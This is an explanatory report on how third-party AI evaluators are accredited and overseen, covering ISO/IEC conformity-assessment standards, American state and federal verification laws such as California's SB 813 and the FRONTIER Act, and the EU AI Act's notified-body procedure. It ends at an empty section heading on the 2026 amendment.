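# Accrediting Third-Party AI Evaluators and Limiting Their Discretion

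## How accreditation works and what an AI evaluator does

An AI evaluator is an outside body that tests an AI system or examines the safety practices of its developer, the company that built it. Evaluators include government institutes, non-profit research groups and commercial certifiers. Lawmakers, corporate buyers and insurers have begun to rely on them for judgements they cannot easily make themselves. Anyone who relies on an evaluator needs a reason to trust it. Older industries provide that reason through accreditation, a formal finding by an authoritative body that an evaluator is competent and impartial for a stated range of work.

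Accreditation is part of conformity assessment, the practice of checking whether a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. Most of the rules for conformity assessment come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

### One product through the chain

In the European Union, for example, a manufacturer may not sell a bicycle helmet without a certificate from an evaluator. European law sets safety requirements for the helmet, and a published technical standard turns them into tests, such as dropping a helmeted dummy head onto an anvil. The manufacturer chooses an evaluator, pays it and sends it samples. If the helmet passes, the evaluator issues the certificate. A national accreditation body has usually examined the evaluator beforehand, looking at its staff, equipment, procedures and conflicts of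 interest. The evaluator's home government has also designated it as what the EU calls a notified body, which gives its certificates legal force.

No higher body accredits the accreditation bodies. They generally get their authority from government, and they evaluate one another as peers. The Global Accreditation Cooperation, an international association that took over from two older ones, now provides the common framework for these evaluations, according to ISO's guidance on certification.

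A shorter chain, with no government designation, already exists for AI. The requirements are in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. The American, British and Dutch accreditation bodies (ANAB, UKAS and RvA) have accredited BSI, the British standards and certification body, to certify organisations against it (BSI, 2026). In April 2026 BSI presented a certificate to Accelleo, which sells AI advice, software and computing infrastructure. BSI certified how Accelleo runs its AI work, and nobody in the chain certified that a particular AI system is safe.

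### Accreditation, certification, designation and registration

Certification is an independent body's written statement that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. For example, a carton of eggs with an organic label comes from a farm that was inspected against the organic rules and certified. Accreditation is a formal finding that the inspector's employer is fit to inspect farms.

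Designation is a government's decision that an evaluator may do work that has legal effect. Britain, for example, authorises private garages to carry out the annual roadworthiness test, which older cars must pass to be allowed on public roads. Registration is much weaker. A business joins the company register by filing a form and paying a fee, so being listed is no evidence of the quality of its work. The difference matters for AI because new American state laws include both a designation scheme and a registry of AI auditors.

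Accreditation is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. ISO's *How to become a certification body* leaves the choice to the certifier, and an unaccredited certifier may still be reputable. But governments often rely on accreditation. For instance, firms that assess American defence contractors' cybersecurity must meet ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, to be accredited in the Pentagon's programme, according to ANAB's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 and ISO/IEC 17024:2026 Now Available* (2026).

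### What the main standards require

- ISO/IEC 17011 applies to accreditation bodies. ISO (2017) requires them to be competent, consistent and impartial. They assess evaluators regularly, and can suspend an accreditation, cut part of it or withdraw it altogether.
- ISO/IEC 17025 applies to testing laboratories. A laboratory must be competent, impartial and consistent, and able to generate valid results, according to ANAB's summary of the standard.
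- ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services. ISO (2012) includes rules on non-discriminatory treatment of clients, surveillance after certification, changes to the product, complaints and appeals. A revision had reached final draft by August 2026, according to the German standards institute, DIN (2026).
- ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that audit and certify management systems, meaning an organisation's policies and procedures. ISO (2015) describes the resulting certificate as a demonstration that the system conforms to requirements, works in practice and can achieve the organisation's own stated policy and objectives.
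- ISO/IEC 42006:2025 supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001. ISO (2025) added it because auditors of AI need specialised knowledge; its provisions also cover conflicts of interest and how long an audit should take.

### Why accreditation has a scope

An accreditation body declares an evaluator competent only in the specific tests it has checked, and it lists them. Skill at one test is poor evidence of skill at another, since the equipment, training and likely mistakes all differ. The *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) from A2LA, an American accreditation body, for a laboratory near Barcelona runs to eight pages and pairs tests of vehicle and electronic components with the methods the laboratory may use, down to the edition of the standard. The US government's accreditation programme for laboratories also limits what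 it attests. NIST's *Certificate of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025:2017* (2026) for iBeta, a Colorado firm, covers biometrics testing and attests "technical competence for a defined scope".

A laboratory's name can mislead readers about what its accreditation covers. In June 2026 the Polish research institute NASK announced in *The ICT/AI Testing and Experimentation Facility Has Obtained PCA Accreditation* (2026) that its facility had met ISO/IEC 17025. The accreditation is for security tests on internet-connected consumer devices, but someone who read only the headline might think the facility had proved its competence to test AI models.

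*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should apply the same rule to AI evaluators. An independent verification organization, or IVO, is the name in American laws and bills for an AI evaluator that a government has designated or licensed. The paper says an evaluator approved to assess AI tutors in classrooms should not automatically be allowed to assess the hacking abilities of business software. However, AI test methods change quickly, so a fixed list of methods would soon be out of date. ISO/IEC 17011 partly addresses this problem with a "flexible scope", which lets an evaluator change its methods within a field where the accreditation body has already confirmed its competence. But this flexibility relies more on the evaluator's own judgement.

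### What AI evaluators do

AI evaluation covers several quite different jobs, and they do not all resemble the same standard.

Capability tests measure what a system can do, especially what it could help a malicious person do. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes the methods of Britain's AI Security Institute. In automated tests, the model answers questions and a second model grades the answers against expert-written rubrics. Agent tests give the model tools and a long task, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists probe the model by hand. Uplift studies compare how well people perform a task with the AI and with ordinary tools such as internet search. Capability testing is closest to the work of a testing laboratory under ISO/IEC 17025.

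In a safeguard test, the evaluator checks whether the developer's protections hold when somebody tries to get round them. Running a fixed set of attacks is again laboratory work. Having experts improvise attacks is closer to inspection under ISO/IEC 17020, where a body examines a product against defined requirements. ANAB has accredited one AI inspection programme under that standard, as ANSI announced in *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026). The programme covers the safety of robots and other physical systems. Nvidia owns the laboratory, which serves companies that build with Nvidia's own safety platform, so accreditation does not prove that an inspector is commercially independent.

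Audits of a developer's practices examine the organisation rather than the model. They cover who decides on a release, how the company protects its models from theft, and whether it follows its own safety policy. The nearest standards are ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006. But ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, sets requirements for an organisation and gives no technical specification for any AI system, so a certificate does not automatically mean compliance with the EU's AI Act, as *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) points out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes more thorough audits, in which auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its systems and practices against outside standards as well as its own policies.

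No settled equivalent of ISO/IEC 17065 product certification exists for the most capable general-purpose models. In 2024, the AI Security Institute judged the science "too nascent" for an evaluator to certify a system as safe.

### Where the fit is poor

A laboratory that tests helmets follows a method that its whole industry accepts. A few such methods exist for AI. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) lists ISO/IEC documents on measuring how accurately a system classifies items and on how well neural networks withstand adversarial attacks, along with an IEEE standard for image recognition services. An accreditation body could assess a laboratory against any of these, but none gives a procedure for testing whether a chatbot would help someone make a pathogen.

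For questions like that, evaluators mostly devise their own tests, and researchers dispute what the results mean. Test questions leak into training data, developers tune their models to the test, and a benchmark may not measure the quality it is named for. The obvious remedy, keeping the questions secret, may not always work. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of developers, evaluators and customers. In the simulation, secrecy narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The paper acknowledges that a simulation can only suggest what to look for in real markets.

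Accreditation cannot settle such disputes. Kalkar and colleagues distinguish an evaluator's competence from the validity of its method, because a laboratory may carry out a test flawlessly when the test does not support the conclusion. They also write that neither criteria nor institutions for accrediting AI evaluators yet exist. This is a fair description of capability and safeguard tests on general-purpose models, but too broad for AI evaluation as a whole, given the accreditations of BSI and the Nvidia laboratory.

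AI systems can also change after they are tested. A manufacturer can make the same helmet for years, but a developer may update a model, connect it to new tools or adjust its safeguards at any time. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. The AI Security Institute's most thorough tier of testing takes several weeks, so a developer could in principle make the result outdated before the evaluator has written it up. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to one version, one use and one setting, and require a new review when the developer deploys an update. That is sound, but someone would have to pay for many more evaluations.

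AI evaluators depend on developers for access. An evaluator can buy a helmet in a shop, and some product certification schemes do draw samples from the open market, but an AI developer holds its model's training records, internal logs and unreleased versions. Kalkar and colleagues report that frontier developers largely decide what evaluators assess, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns, and that developers have restricted information and set very short deadlines. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, though disputes over publication soon followed. Access for surveillance can be a condition of keeping a product certificate, but an AI evaluator that issues no certificate can't enforce access this way. Evaluators have tried to set minimum conditions of their own. Dave and colleagues mention a set from the AI Evaluator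 Forum that covers access to models, payment that depends on results, and when staff should stand aside.

### Two ways to be wrong

An evaluator makes a wrongful approval when it passes a system that does not meet the requirements. The best-known case from another industry is the PIP breast implants, which their French maker filled with industrial silicone while holding a valid European certificate. An evaluator makes a wrongful refusal when it fails a system that does meet the requirements, delays assessing it or declines to assess it. Both errors are defined by the requirements rather than by safety, so if a system meets badly written requirements and then hurts someone, the fault lies with whoever wrote them.

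The same test can produce either error. An evaluator that does too little to draw out a model's abilities will underestimate them, and may pass a dangerous system. If it practises on the tasks it later uses for scoring, it will overestimate them, and may hold back a harmless one. The AI Security Institute recognises both risks and keeps its practice tasks separate from its test tasks. Moving the pass mark makes one error less likely but the other more likely, so reducing both requires better evidence. Bad approvals are also easier to discover, because they may lead to injuries that investigators can trace. Bad refusals lose developers money and deprive other people of benefits they never learn about.

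Two honest evaluators can reach different decisions from the same results when methods are unsettled. This room for judgement is called discretion, and it matters most when the evaluator is a gatekeeper, a body whose refusal keeps a product off the market or deprives it of a legal or commercial benefit.

A certifier can act as a gatekeeper without a legal veto if customers require its certificate. Public and private organisations increasingly require accredited certification in their contracts, according to UKAS's *Certification Body Accreditation*, and a supplier without it loses the work even though no law forbids its product. Brundage and colleagues expect something similar for AI. Government and corporate buyers could favour developers that pass audits, insurers could use audit findings to decide whom to cover, and a company facing a lawsuit could cite an audit as evidence of reasonable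 care. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems, so they have an interest in this outcome, but certification already works in a similar way in other trades. Connecticut has already passed a law covering part of this, which sets up a pilot scheme where verified companies can obtain evidentiary support in civil cases.

Any arrangement for AI evaluators therefore has to settle who approves them, who pays them, who can afford them, and who is responsible for their errors. In the helmet example, the manufacturer chooses and pays the evaluator. Most private evaluation of frontier AI systems works the same way today, under the developer-pays model.

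## Governments that designate private evaluators: the American laws and bills

Several American lawmakers want to continue to have developers pay for their own evaluations, but add a government body that decides which evaluators are good enough. California enacted such a scheme, SB 813, in September 2026. Connecticut's legislature has passed a small pilot, and two members of Congress have proposed a national licence. Illinois, by contrast, requires large developers to undergo audits but leaves them to find a qualified auditor.

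### The case for licensing private experts

The idea predates these bills. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators for AI. The government would set the required outcomes, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods. Officials would check whether the regulators achieved the outcomes and revoke the licences of those that did not.

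Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, makes much the same argument. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can, so Fathom favours "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world results. Jerry McNerney, the state senator who wrote the bill, wanted standards from outside experts "who can nimbly adapt to evolving technology", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, argued in a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) that technical requirements in a statute may be obsolete before they take effect, so a public body should publish criteria and keep them current while independent experts apply them.

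A developer can change a model in days, and no legislature can update a list of tests that quickly. Supporters of private evaluators argue that the government only has to choose competent evaluators and remove bad ones, and that neither job requires officials to test models themselves.

Fathom's precedents are less convincing. The Financial Accounting Standards Board writes accounting rules but doesn't audit companies. NIST, cited for its cybersecurity frameworks, is a government agency. Only LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings, resembles private verification, and it rates environmental performance, where a mistake rarely injures anyone.

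Fathom also has a stake in the outcome. In 2025 it estimated that only a handful of organisations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify under the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). If that estimate was right, the market would begin with very little competition.

### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

An early version of SB 813, from March 2025, offered developers far more than the final law does. The state's Attorney General would have designated private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been an affirmative defence, meaning that a defendant could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that the system was certified at the time. The only exception was intentional misconduct.

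The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis described this as "near total immunity" and gave the example of a company that puts certified software into its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family would have no claim against the company or the developer. The analysis added that companies using a certified system would have a reason not to look for dangers, because harm from dangers they did not know about would not count as intentional.

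The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good safety standards, and that injured people should not lose their rights because of poor ones. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute pointed out that the shield would apply even while the Attorney General was revoking the certifier's designation. The committee's analysis also warned that certifiers competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards.

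McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the other side produced contrary evidence that the court accepted. The presumption protected only developers, whereas the defence had also covered companies that used the system. It was also a much weaker benefit, since an injured person with a credible expert witness could probably have overcome it. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813* (2025) still listed the presumption in May 2025. The bill stalled in committee later that month, according to BillTrack50's *CA SB813* (2025).

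McNerney revived the bill in January 2026 without the presumption. The Senate's floor analysis doesn't explain the change. The most likely reason is the objections to any legal shield, but nobody involved appears to have said so publicly. Removing the presumption exposed the bill to the opposite complaint. TechNet, a trade association that had opposed the 2025 version on other grounds, now wrote that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

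The June 2026 version of SB 813 would have created a seven-member state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards, with IVOs checking systems against the advanced ones. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could master every field in which companies use AI. Later amendments, recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), removed the commission and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. The Assembly then passed the bill by 67 votes to 6, and no senator voted against the final version, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

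### What SB 813 does now

The governor signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Its final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the rules for becoming an IVO but sets no deadline for designating one.

An applicant must show its qualifications, address the agency's criteria and supply documents that let officials check its claims. It must also describe the benchmarks, technologies, metrics and methods it proposes to use. This puts the regulatory-markets idea into practice, because the evaluator proposes how to test and the state decides whether the proposal is good enough.

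The agency must consider at least four things about each applicant:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
- how it manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the company it assesses

An IVO may accept payment from that company at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. An evaluator that hopes for repeat business still has a reason to please its client. The 2025 version called for independence from the AI industry as a whole, but under the final wording an IVO could earn all its income from AI developers, as long as none of them controls its conclusions.

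The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, and the law lists six grounds for it to consider:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
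- lapses in cybersecurity

This list does not include harm. The 2025 version allowed the Attorney General to revoke a designation if a certified system caused significant harm, which is the sort of accountability for results that Fathom says it wants. The agency could perhaps treat a serious failure as evidence of incompetence, but it may struggle to learn of one. Each IVO must report every year on its methods, governance and funding, and on any changes to its application, but not on how many systems it passed or what happened to them afterwards.

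No developer has to hire an IVO. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The benefit to developers is modest and uncertain. The clause applies whatever the audit found, so an audit that found serious problems could hurt the developer in court. It also applies to any auditor who followed an identified standard, whether or not that auditor is an IVO. Courts could already weigh such evidence, as the Consumer Attorneys had argued, so a developer gains little legally by choosing an IVO over another competent auditor. Designation may matter more to customers and insurers.

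### California's registry of auditors

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, became law on the same day. It covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs for its AI systems to comply with California law. The Government Operations Agency must open a registry by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct such an audit without registering, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

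An auditor can register without passing a test of competence or holding any accreditation. It pays a fee and submits its contact details, the laws it audits under, any accreditations and a description of up to 500 words. It also files its standard procedure, with the basis for any claims about the procedure's accuracy. The registry must carry a notice that the state does not endorse anyone on it.

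Registered auditors may not audit a company if a financial or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and they may not check their own work. They may not assign anyone to an audit who held a responsible job at the client, in the area under audit, in the previous 12 months. Individuals may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are working on the audit. The final text lets them do so as soon as the audit ends, whereas the original bill barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months afterward (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1405*, 2025).

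Every audit report must describe what the auditor could not assess and where it lacked evidence or access. This rule is useful because developers control so much of the evidence, but the report goes to the client, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

An auditor may not stop its employees from reporting suspected violations to the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the registry, and may not retaliate against those who do. The agency can investigate complaints, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to prosecutors. Before removing an auditor, it must give written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from much of this, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy.

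AB 1405 does not require any company to undergo an audit. California had enacted no such requirement by July 2026, although at least four bills had included one at some stage, according to the Assembly committee. Business groups had argued that AI auditing lacked standards and a way to hold auditors to account, and California has responded by regulating the auditors first.

### Illinois requires the audit first

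Of the three states with major frontier AI laws (California, New York and Illinois), only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its SB 315, enacted in July 2026, applies this requirement to developers that build the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance with the act and assess its internal controls, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

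Illinois's conflict rules resemble California's. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The auditor's fee may not depend on the findings, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. Auditors get access to unredacted material, according to Wilson Sonsini, and the developer must publish a summary of the audit within 30 days. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report.

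The law firms' summaries mention no state body that approves auditors in advance. The developer decides who is competent, and Illinois would discover a poor choice only afterwards, if at all. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but few accepted methods exist for testing frontier models. That shortage is less of a problem because auditors mostly check whether the developer did what the act and its own published safety framework require. An experienced auditor can do this with ordinary methods, such as reading records and interviewing staff. But a developer could get a good report by following a weak framework. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

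### Connecticut's five places

Connecticut's pilot runs from 1 October 2027 to 31 March 2031. Section 47 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) lets the state's Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five IVOs. The section replaced a very similar one in another bill, SB 5, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *sHB 5222* (2026).

Applicants have unusual freedom to set their own standards. Each one names the harms it intends to prevent, proposes a definition of acceptable risk, and chooses metrics and targets for measuring that risk. An IVO for children's chatbots, for instance, could propose a maximum rate of dangerous answers. The department can reject the proposal, but lawmakers gave it no standard for acceptable risk. The IVO must also have procedures for reassessing a model if the developer later makes a material change, such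 as new training data or a new intended use.

Evidence of verification is admissible only when a private party sues over personal injury or property damage, and only for a risk within the scope the state approved. A developer cannot use it against the Attorney General or a state agency. A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the IVO or failed to make corrections the IVO required.

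Unlike California, Connecticut lists harm as a ground for removal. The consumer protection commissioner may suspend an IVO if a verified model causes the kind of harm the programme was meant to prevent and the failure reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. The second condition is sensible because even a good evaluator will sometimes pass a system that later hurts someone. The department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after the pilot starts, so it may have few verified models and fewer lawsuits to learn from.

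### The federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the director of the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Every six months, the IVO would check the developer's compliance and judge whether its safety measures were adequate. The draft would also restrict state AI legislation for three years, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains. This could disrupt the state schemes before they have produced much evidence.

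Obernolte and Trahan turned one part of the draft into a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It was still in a House committee in early September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill separates two kinds of evaluation that Illinois and California leave partly mixed. A large frontier developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework, and the auditor would need no licence. A very large one would also need a licensed IVO to assess whether its framework and practices are adequate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines "very large" as having more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The IVO would assess the developer at least every six months, and the developer would have 14 days to respond, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*.

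A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Applicants would have to show independence from the AI industry and submit a plan of their methods, and the Under Secretary would have to find every element of the plan adequate. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, likes that it puts no detailed technical standards into law and lets the government intervene only when a catastrophic risk is imminent.

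However, the bill's central test is vague. A developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A catastrophic risk is the risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. There is no agreed way to weigh a model's usefulness to millions of people against a small chance of such an event, so a licence holder would have a great deal of discretion.

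The rules for revoking a licence would encourage IVOs to use that discretion strictly. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified fell short of the acceptable level, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored adequate advice. No listed ground for revocation covers an IVO that wrongly finds a developer's precautions inadequate. IVOs would also get broad immunity from lawsuits, so their main risk would come from a wrongful approval. But they would also need to attract clients, which would encourage leniency, and it is hard to predict which pressure would be stronger.

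### The schemes side by side

| Scheme | Status | Who approves evaluators | Compulsory? | What a pass is worth | Who is evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Government Operations Agency | No | The audit is relevant evidence in lawsuits, whatever its result | Any company that chooses to hire an IVO |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registry due by 1 January 2029 | Nobody; auditors register | No, but auditors must register | No added legal benefit | Companies auditing their AI controls for state law |
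| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 1 January 2028 | Nobody; the developer picks a qualified auditor | Yes, every year | Evidence of compliance with the act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Connecticut pilot | Passed; runs October 2027 to March 2031 | Department of Consumer Protection | No | Evidence in some private lawsuits | Developers within an IVO's approved scope |
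| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Bill in committee | Nobody; the developer picks a qualified auditor | Yes, every year | Evidence of compliance with its own framework | Large frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment | Bill in committee | Under Secretary of Commerce | Yes, at least every six months | Evidence that its precautions are adequate | Very large frontier developers |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Director of the federal AI standards centre | Yes, twice a year | Evidence of compliance and adequate precautions | Large frontier developers |

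No enacted scheme both requires evaluation and has a government approve the evaluators. Developers could get both by hiring a California IVO for their Illinois audit, since designation would be good evidence of competence. But Illinois's audits begin the day California's criteria are due, so the first auditors will probably start work before any IVO exists.

Clark and Hadfield's proposal depended on requiring every company to buy oversight. A strict evaluator could then still find customers, provided that the government removed lenient evaluators from the market. The California and Connecticut schemes are voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can decline to be evaluated. The two states may therefore learn less about the companies they are most worried about than about others.

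Removing bad evaluators is also harder than supporters of this model suggest. A government can judge a certifier of common products by counting the injuries those products cause. But catastrophes on the scale that the FRONTIER Act describes are rare, and a careless evaluator might work for years without one. Officials would have to judge its methods before anything went wrong, which requires much of the technical expertise that licensing private experts was supposed to make unnecessary.

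## Accreditation to common standards: the European and Singaporean systems

California and Connecticut will each judge evaluators by their own criteria, and neither has to accept an evaluator that the other has approved. The European Union instead sets one list of requirements for all 27 member states. Under its AI Act, a body that meets the requirements in one country can certify AI systems for sale throughout the EU. Singapore is setting up a smaller scheme for firms that test chatbots and other generative AI applications.

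### The case for common standards

Supporters of this approach argue that shared rules restrain both careless and unreasonable evaluators. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes how EU product law deals with the careless ones. Each country has a single accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors private evaluators. (All four authors work for Germany's.) Peer reviews between these bodies should also expose a country that approves weak evaluators.

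Evaluators that refuse systems unreasonably are harder to restrain, because they can always say they were being careful. The EU limits their discretion through harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards organisations write at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. If a system meets a harmonised standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers. For example, if a standard specified how to measure the error rate of a face recognition system, a notified body would find it hard to justify failing a system because its own engineers preferred another method.

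A developer can also choose among notified bodies anywhere in the EU, so one stubborn evaluator cannot keep a system off the market. Each notified body must tell the others which certificates it has refused, withdrawn or restricted, so a developer with a bad system cannot easily hide a refusal. This may be hard on a developer that was wrongly refused, because the second body will start out suspicious.

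Other industries have long used this approach. A supporter quoted in ICAEW's *How to prepare for the EU AI Act's conformity assessments* said that medical device makers have faced this kind of scrutiny for many years, whereas people from software companies are not used to it.

The argument is strongest where good standards exist. The standards for AI are late, and without them two notified bodies could reach different decisions about the same system and both have defensible reasons.

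### How an evaluator becomes a notified body

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the amended Act, sets out the procedure in Articles 28 to 39. Each member state must have at least one notifying authority, which assesses applicants and monitors them afterwards. The authority may not sell consultancy or compete with the bodies it supervises. The official who approves an applicant must not be the one who assessed it.

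An evaluator applies in the country where it is established and lists the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess. It includes an accreditation certificate if it has one. Accreditation is optional, but an applicant without it must supply other documents to prove that it meets the Act's requirements. The main ones are these:

- **Independence.** The body must be independent of the developer, of the developer's competitors and of any other company with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and it may not offer consultancy that could compromise its judgement.
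- **Competence.** It must have enough permanent staff who understand the relevant types of AI, the data and the legal requirements. It may subcontract work if the developer agrees, but it needs enough expertise of its own to judge the results, and it remains fully responsible for them.
- **Insurance.** It must have liability insurance, unless its home state accepts liability or carries out the assessments itself.
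- **Confidentiality and security.** It must protect what it learns from developers and have suitable cybersecurity.

The European independence rule is stricter than California's, which requires only that an evaluator be independent of the company it assesses. The European rule also covers ties to competitors, which would give an evaluator a reason to refuse a good system, so it guards against wrongful refusals as well as wrongful approvals. An inspection laboratory owned by an AI developer, such as Nvidia's, would struggle to qualify. However, the rule still allows a notified body to earn its income from the developers that choose it.

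Once the authority is satisfied with an applicant, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant is accredited and two months if it is not. If nobody objects, the applicant can start work. If somebody does, the Commission consults the applicant and the country that approved it, then decides whether the approval was justified. Two weeks is very little time for 26 other governments to examine an unfamiliar evaluator, so in practice they will rely on the accreditation body's judgment.

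A notifying authority that has good reason to doubt one of its bodies must investigate, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The Commission can also investigate. If it finds that a body no longer qualifies and the body's home country does not act, it can withdraw the designation itself. This safeguard is useful because a national authority may be reluctant to shut down a local firm or admit that it approved the wrong one.

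When a notified body loses its designation, the authority makes it suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. Its other certificates can stay valid for nine months if the national authority where the developer is based confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Without this provision, an evaluator's failure could force safe systems off the market.

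Evaluators outside the EU can act as notified bodies only if the EU has an agreement with their country. A Californian IVO or an accredited Singaporean tester would therefore not automatically be recognized in the EU, and the standards in this system are shared mostly within the EU.

### Which systems need a notified body

Most of the AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk will never be assessed by a notified body. Article 43 sets out several assessment procedures for high-risk systems.

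| Type of AI system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications | The developer or a notified body, as the developer prefers |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body |
| Biometric systems that need a notified body, for use by police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | A public market surveillance authority, acting as the notified body |
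| Other listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, education and critical infrastructure | The developer |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and some other regulated products | Whoever the product law requires |
| AI in vehicles, aircraft and, since July 2026, machinery | The authorities or bodies named in separate rules for those products |

Biometric systems here are those that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or infer their emotions. By contrast, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants checks its own compliance. The Commission can extend the notified-body requirement to such uses after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

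When a notified body does assess a biometric system, it examines the system's technical documentation and the developer's quality management system. Annex VII of the Act gives it access to the training and test data it needs. If the developer's tests are unsatisfactory, the notified body must run adequate ones itself.

The lack of standards makes more work for notified bodies. A biometrics developer may assess itself only if it can apply a harmonised standard or the Commission's substitute, so while neither exists, every such developer needs a notified body. Notified bodies would then have their largest caseload before either exists to guide their decisions.

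For AI in products, the Act uses the assessment procedures in existing product law. Such AI is high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component, and the product law requires an outside assessment. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid that assessment by following harmonised standards. To do so under the Act, the manufacturer must also follow standards or specifications that cover all of the Act's requirements for the AI.

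Jacobs and colleagues object that this method takes too little account of the risks AI adds. Existing product laws decide which products are dangerous enough to need an outside assessor, and legislators mostly had other hazards in mind when they wrote them. A simple product might become dangerous when its maker adds AI, yet remain in a category that needs no outside check. Jacobs and colleagues also doubt that procedures written for ordinary products always suit AI. The gap they describe follows from the text of the Act, although as employees of an accreditation body they might be expected to favour more outside assessment.

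### What the 2026 amendment changed

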